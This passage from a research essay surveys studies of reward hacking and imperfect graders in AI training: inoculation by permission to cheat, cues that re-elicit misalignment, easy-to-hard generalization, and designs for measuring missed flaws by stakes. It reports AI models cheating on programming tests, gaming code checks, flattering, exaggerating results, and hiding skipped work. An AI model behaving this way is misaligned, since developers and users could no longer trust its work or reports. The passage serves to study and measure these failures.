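In reinforcement learning, giving a model permission to cheat can prevent the worse behaviour that otherwise follows. Jose and Stastny's models still cheated on the programming problems when they had permission, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny report that permission was also the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study, but that another outside replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

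Giving the model permission to cheat also has a drawback. In *Countdown-Code*, it nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer games honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the bad examples beforehand worked better, and the model solved about 78% of the games. However, that requires a reliable way to recognise bad examples, which is available for the number game but not for a task about a hospital merger.

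A developer might also want protection against cheating in training it doesn't control. Jose and Stastny tried to provide this by first training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended its view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than in runs with neither the documents nor permission to cheat (0.25 to 0.36 across five runs).

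### Cues that bring the behaviour back

A model that passes ordinary tests after one of these remedies may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found this for each of three remedies: giving the model permission, mixing bad examples with good ones, and adding good examples afterwards.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, the training data mixed insecure programs with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure programs, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. With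 only 20% insecure programs, the rate was 22.3% if the prompt asked for answers in a format that looked like code.

After inoculation, the original instruction could still bring back the bad behaviour, and so could a harmless instruction of similar form or even one that meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could bring back misaligned behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine bad behaviour to contexts marked with an invented word, but three other cues raised the model's misalignment score from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51.

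Developers may struggle to find such cues by reading prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal state was a better predictor of which prompts brought a behaviour back than similarity in wording. That result covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

Given these findings, it matters again which tasks are graded badly. Suppose a developer grades 95% of its training tasks well, and the other 5% are research projects whose results it can't check. The model might behave well in ordinary tests and badly on research, where the developer would have the most trouble noticing bad behavior. This is an extrapolation from small experiments, most of which trained models to imitate examples. Dubiński and colleagues found less of the problem when a model learned from its own answers or from examples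 with written reasoning. Both are closer to how developers use reinforcement learning.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt doubts that permission is enough in practice, because inoculation prompting and similar techniques haven't overcome the exaggeration and skipped work he saw. He thinks permission might significantly reduce a different risk, that a model games its training while hiding plans to gain power.

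Greenblatt's experience is compatible with the successful experiments, because those experiments mostly used exploits that a developer can describe in a sentence. Jose and Stastny cite research showing that complex traits need specific instructions. A developer can easily give permission to end a program early, but would find it harder to describe a habit of leaving out whichever part of a project a grader is least likely to check. Hard research projects may also resemble the badly graded tasks in training closely enough to cue the habits learned on them. Neither explanation has direct evidence from the models Greenblatt used.

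### From easy questions to hard ones

Good habits would have to spread the other way, from tasks that developers can grade reliably to tasks they can't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether accuracy spreads this way. They either trained models on easy questions with answers, such as school science, or put a few in the prompt, and then tested the models on hard questions, such as college science.

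They compared the results with those of models that had seen hard questions and models that had seen none:

**share of gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)**

If a model scores 50% on the hard questions with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gain from hard ones. Across four sets of questions, the share was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues think easy examples draw out knowledge that the model already has, regardless of how hard the question is.

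Hase and colleagues also found that easy examples could be better than hard ones if the hard ones were more expensive or more often mislabeled. This weakens the pessimist's case, since a developer with an unreliable grader for hard tasks might lose little by not using it. But the researchers warn that the benefit may shrink if the difference in difficulty is large enough.

Training on easy tasks might help graders even more than the models they grade. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which reward models trained on easy tasks could judge harder ones, even when models trained directly on easy answers didn't necessarily improve on the harder tasks. In that study, reinforcement learning on easy tasks alone could do better than training on all the tasks. If these results held for work that people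 can't check, developers could train a grader on tasks with known answers and use it on that work.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) was less encouraging. It compared training and test questions over a continuous range of difficulty. Its results suggest that for large models on complex problems, such as competition mathematics, simple training on easy examples helps less as the problems get harder.

Kordi and colleagues retested the question with a finer measure of difficulty. They used the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and a formula from educational testing:

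**probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))**

The researchers used the results to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. They then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others.

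Training on one group of questions sometimes helped with others, but mostly with groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than they had with no training. Neither training on the easiest questions nor training on the hardest produced consistent gains across the whole range of difficulty.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hase and colleagues report the benefit of easy examples as a share of the benefit of hard ones. That share can be 80% even when hard examples raise scores by only a few points. They also mostly measured difficulty by human standards, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures are often poor indicators of what is difficult for models. Questions with longer answers tended to be harder for models on one mathematics benchmark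 (a correlation of 0.56) but slightly easier on a broad set of academic questions (−0.28).

For the dispute about graders, though, the human measures may be more relevant. Hase and colleagues wanted to separate questions that people can label correctly from those they can't, which is close to measuring how hard answers are to check. Kordi and colleagues measured how hard the tasks themselves were. Neither group could use tasks that are impossible to check, because both needed the right answers to score the models.

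### Skill and honesty

All these easy-to-hard studies measure skill, since they count how often a model gives the right answer. A model could improve at college physics after training on school physics and still hide that it had skipped parts of a research project. Researchers have widely tested whether skill learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, but they know much less about whether honesty does.

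Honesty might carry over to other tasks more easily than skill. A model can't solve a problem without the necessary knowledge, but it usually needs no new knowledge to report that it skipped an experiment. Opus 4.5 typically admitted skipped work when Greenblatt asked, so training on checkable tasks might only have to make such admissions routine.

There is some evidence that removing a bad habit on one kind of task reduces it on others. In *Countdown-Code*, the researchers lowered the reward for cheating on the number game. With the largest penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the harder LeetCode. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a method trained to curb flattery also reduced the gaming of code tests from 61.3% to 48.2%. But these experiments mostly undid cheating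 that the researchers had taught, and tests could still reveal cheating in the programs.

Good behaviour in conversation seems to carry over less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure programs and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models then answered ordinary questions well, but gave misaligned answers again when prompts had features of code. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of training on documents about good AI behaviour often didn't survive later training or extend to more realistic tests.

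Hard tasks also give a model a stronger incentive to drop an honest habit, because honest work fails more often on them. Thaman's results on harder office tasks suggest that honesty on easy tasks does not reliably carry over to hard ones.

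## What study could tell the two views apart

None of the studies so far compared a grader's error rate on important tasks with its error rate on unimportant ones. The comparison is hard because researchers can only count the errors that somebody has found. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 100 pieces of work, 80 with minor flaws and 20 with serious but well-hidden ones. If later checks find 90% of the minor flaws and 20% of the serious ones, the known errors will be 72 minor ones and four serious ones. Serious errors will then make up about 5% of the known errors, but 20% of all the errors the grader made.

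The list could also exaggerate the share of serious errors, since customers complain about a deleted database but not about a clumsy sentence. Nobody can tell from the list alone which way it is skewed.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many bugs an inspection has missed. Suppose two reviewers independently search the same batch of work. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40. If that reviewer also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 60:

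**estimated total = first count × second count / flaws on both lists = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60**

Together the reviewers found 50 different flaws, so both missed about 10.

This estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the batch contains 60 ordinary flaws and 40 that neither reviewer could recognise. The reviewers' lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60, but they would have missed 50 flaws instead of 10. The estimate is also too low if the reviewers think alike. If they had learned from the same handbook and 25 flaws appeared on both lists, the formula would give 48, and they would seem to have missed only three.

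*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow some bugs to be harder to find than others. These versions need more reviewers, at least four, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014). If many flaws appear on only one reviewer's list, many more probably remain. But no version can count flaws that no reviewer would ever find.

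False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) assumes for simplicity that reviewers never report an error that isn't there. If five of the flaws that only the first reviewer reported were false alarms, the estimate should have been about 53, not 60.

AI judges would be poor reviewers because they make many of the same mistakes. A better study would combine people who work differently, such as one who runs a program and one who reads it, remove their false alarms, and treat the remaining count as a minimum.

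### Studies that grade errors by harm

Medical researchers have gone furthest in weighing errors by the harm they do, partly because medicine already has scales for rating harm. The World Health Organization's scale runs from no harm to death, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) mentions another for potential harm when the patient's outcome is unknown.

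*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice graver faults more often in the work of other AI agents. The agents looked up test results and ordered drugs in a simulated system of patient records. Ghafouri planted one fault in each of 416 copies of correct runs and assigned each fault one of four harm levels. Six judges then assessed the copies and the originals. When the judges could see the full record, the rate at which they flagged runs was 75 percentage points higher for the faulty copies than for the originals. This difference was 16 points larger for the gravest faults than for the others.

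This favours the optimist, but only 12 faults were in the gravest group, and nine of those were wrong doses, which the judges caught fairly reliably anyway. No clinician had reviewed the harm levels either. The judges did much worse when an agent misreported a value from the patient's record. All 18 faults that most judges missed in the top two harm levels were of this kind. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 passing verdicts, and in nine the judge had noted the contradiction but still passed the run.

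Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took correct AI-written notes of medical consultations and removed one fact from each, such as a drug allergy. They then tested whether judges with the transcript scored the damaged note lower than the intact one. The best of eight ordinary judge designs scored 68% for critical facts, 59% for supporting facts and 57% for peripheral ones, where guessing would give 50%. It did slightly better on more serious omissions but poorly on all of them. Given a single note, it flagged 8.3% of notes missing a fact and 6.5% of complete ones. The eight designs did far better when a note contained an added or altered fact, scoring between 79% and 94%.

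In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions in medical cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made.

A grader can miss serious flaws more often than minor ones overall even if, among both omissions and false statements, it catches serious flaws more often. Suppose it misses 60% of serious omissions and 70% of minor ones, and 15% of serious false statements and 20% of minor ones. If omissions make up 80% of serious flaws and 20% of minor flaws, and the rest are false statements, the grader misses 51% of serious flaws and 30% of minor ones. Testing whether this happens requires flaws that occur naturally, because an experimenter who plants flaws also chooses the proportion of omissions.

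Wu and colleagues weighted the errors in the advice by harm, but they did not weight a grader's errors that way. Researchers could do so by giving the same advice to an ordinary grader and using the specialists' ratings to add up the harm in whatever it passes.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) came closer to weighting a grader's errors by stakes. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 medical scenarios and weighted each from 1, where caution was the right response, to 4, for emergencies. Two AI evaluators then scored the harm that models' answers did by leaving things out. The first followed a detailed protocol Gringras wrote, and the second used a simpler marking scheme. The second evaluator found no harm in 477 (87%) of the 551 answers in which the first found harm.

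The disagreement remained when Gringras weighted the scores by stakes, but this doesn't show whether the disagreement was worse in emergencies. Physicians had also scored only seven of the answers the stricter evaluator marked, so we can't be certain that evaluator was right.

None of these studies took a sample of real graded work, established the correct verdicts and weighted the grader's errors by harm.

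### Sampling and rating the work

A study to tell the two views apart would start with a grader in actual use and sample both the work it passed and the work it failed, because neither group alone shows what share of wrong work the grader passes. Suppose the grader passed 900 of 1,000 reports, and experts recheck 100 of the passes and all 100 failures. They find six wrong reports among the passes and 80 among the failures. Scaled up to all 900 passes, the six become 54, which makes 134 wrong reports in total. The grader therefore passed 54 of 134 wrong reports, a false-acceptance rate of 40%, even though 94% of the reports it passed were sound.

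Before anyone grades the work, one panel would sort the tasks by how hard they are to check, and another would sort them by stakes. Competent checkers could rate difficulty by spending a fixed hour on similar work with known verdicts. People who know the field could rate stakes by estimating the financial loss, repair time or injury that a wrong verdict would cause. The panels should be separate because someone who finds a task hard to check may assume it is also important.

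The study needs to rate both the stakes of each task and how hard it is to check, because optimists can accept that errors become more common as checking gets harder. Suppose a grader errs on 5% of easy-to-check tasks and 20% of hard-to-check ones, whatever the stakes. If 30% of low-stakes tasks and 30% of high-stakes tasks are hard to check, the error rate is 9.5% for both, and the optimists are right. If 60% of high-stakes tasks are hard to check, their error rate is 14%, and the pessimists are right. So the study also needs a random sample of all tasks, to show how often high-stakes tasks are hard to check.

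Other people would rate the severity of each flaw without knowing whether the grader had caught it, because someone who knows a flaw was missed might be tempted to excuse it as trivial. These raters need written definitions. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models rate the importance of the same facts without definitions, the models barely agreed more than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two severity judges in *ERRORQUAKE* reached only 0.29. With written definitions, a different pair of models in Fox and colleagues' study reached 0.66 on another set of facts. When those two models disagreed, the researchers used the lower rating, which can hide a serious flaw that only one rater recognises. Reporting both ratings would be better.

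Human raters have similar difficulties. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Reviewers said yes in 80.3% of the reviews, and the two reviewers agreed in 69.2% of cases. That is only slightly more than the 68% or so expected if each had said yes at random 80.3% of the time.

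The researchers would establish the correct verdicts by experiment or formal proof where they could, and by expert panel elsewhere. Expert work can be unreliable. Fox and colleagues audited 98 consultation notes that clinicians had written as reference answers, and every one differed from its transcript on at least one material point. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians agreed only moderately about which answers were appropriate (kappa 0.47), and all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. If experts disagree this much, the study should report its results under both the strict standard and the lenient one.

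The experts also shouldn't simply apply the grader's own marking scheme. In Gringras's study, two physicians used the same scheme as the lenient evaluator, and they agreed with the evaluator about as well as with each other. The scheme allowed only a low harm score for a refusal that told the patient where to get help, so anyone who followed it would overlook the same harm.

### What each view predicts

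| Measurement | Optimistic view | Pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | No more common on high-stakes tasks than on low-stakes ones | More common on high-stakes tasks, mainly those that are hard to check |
| False rejections | Mostly about form, and no more common when the stakes are high | More common on hard-to-check tasks, including many with high stakes |
| Severity of missed flaws | The grader misses a smaller share of serious flaws than of minor ones | The grader misses at least as large a share of serious flaws, especially where checking is hard |
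| Change during training | Error rates on high-stakes tasks stay level or fall as developers repair the grader | False acceptances become more common, fastest on high-stakes tasks that are hard to check |

The results could be mixed. For example, a grader might reject more good work on important tasks without accepting more bad work. The loss formula, with separate stakes for each kind of error, would then show which effect was larger.

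The study would have to be large. Suppose the grader misses 5% of flawed work when the stakes are low and 10% when they are high. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none, the study needs about 430 flawed pieces of work in each group:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430**

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Two levels of stakes and two of checking difficulty make four groups, which need about 1,720 flawed pieces in total. If one piece in five is flawed, experts have to check 8,600 pieces to find that many. At five hours each, this would take 43,000 hours.

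Telling a 5% miss rate from a 20% one would require about 72 flawed pieces per group, or around 7,200 hours of checking. Much smaller samples provide little evidence. For example, a judge that misses 20% of the most serious faults would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 12 in Ghafouri's study.

Even 8,600 pieces may not be enough to measure errors on the rarest and most important tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that experts who review a sample of cases can't systematically detect rare but severe failures. If one task in 1,000 carries most of the stakes, a random sample of 8,600 would include about nine such tasks. Researchers would have to deliberately look for more.

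### Cheaper ways to get correct verdicts

Developers could keep graded work and check it again once they have stronger checkers or know how the work turned out, much as Epoch AI used an AI-assisted review to look for errors in FrontierMath. This would test graders on flaws that occur naturally in real work. In a small example, Ghafouri ran a stricter program on 587 runs that a benchmark's grader had accepted, and the program flagged nine (1.5%). In all nine, the agent had rightly placed no order but hadn't looked up the test result needed to justify that decision. This result fits the optimistic view, though the program could only find faults that Ghafouri had written rules for.

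The old and new graders may also make the same mistakes. The mathematicians who worked with Ballon and colleagues checked only answers on which two judges disagreed. If both judges were wrong about 2% of the 3,843 answers on which they agreed, the mathematicians would have missed about 77 more errors. A study that regrades old work would therefore also need experts to check a random sample of the verdicts on which the graders agree.

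Several rounds of this, each with a stronger checker, would be more informative than one. An optimist should reconsider if each round finds graver errors than the last, or more errors on high-stakes tasks, because the errors still undiscovered would probably be worse. A pessimist should reconsider if successive rounds find mostly minor errors that are no more common on high-stakes tasks than on others.

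If researchers plant the flaws themselves, they know the correct verdicts and can include as many serious flaws as they need. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes testing medical AI judges on known errors of every severity. Researchers could also separate how serious an error is from how easy it is to spot by changing one number in each of two copies of a report, making a dose dangerous in one copy and altering a harmless detail in the other.

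Farrow and colleagues give an example in which a hundredfold dose error left an answer's score practically unchanged. They found that marking schemes work best when they explicitly check the relevant facts, and that they often miss errors their writers didn't anticipate. The person who plants the flaws therefore shouldn't see the marking scheme first.

Some flaws are easier to plant than others. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Still, optimists should reconsider if graders miss dangerous changes as often as harmless ones of the same size, and pessimists should do so if graders catch nearly all the dangerous changes, even in work that is hard to check.

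To study training, researchers could deliberately use a grader too weak for the work, such as a small model or a hurried non-specialist, and have experts establish the correct verdicts. This would imitate a future in which AI systems do work their graders can't follow. Wen and colleagues did something similar with hurried evaluators but didn't separate tasks by stakes. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all the error rates in their survey come from fixed sets of answers, and that researchers haven't directly measured how often a policy produces exploitable false acceptances as it trains. To measure this, researchers could save the policy at five points during training and have experts check new answers from each of the four groups every time.

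The same experiment could test whether developers fix the failures that matter. Developers could repair the grader in half of the training runs, but they would learn only about failures that a customer would notice. If false acceptances still rose fastest on high-stakes tasks in those runs, an optimist should reconsider. A pessimist should reconsider if false acceptances on high-stakes tasks stayed level or fell even in the runs without repairs.

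The experiment can only include work that experts can check, which rules out tasks like the hospital merger. Researchers could measure how fast errors increase as checking gets harder and extrapolate to those tasks, but they would have no correct verdicts to test the extrapolation against.
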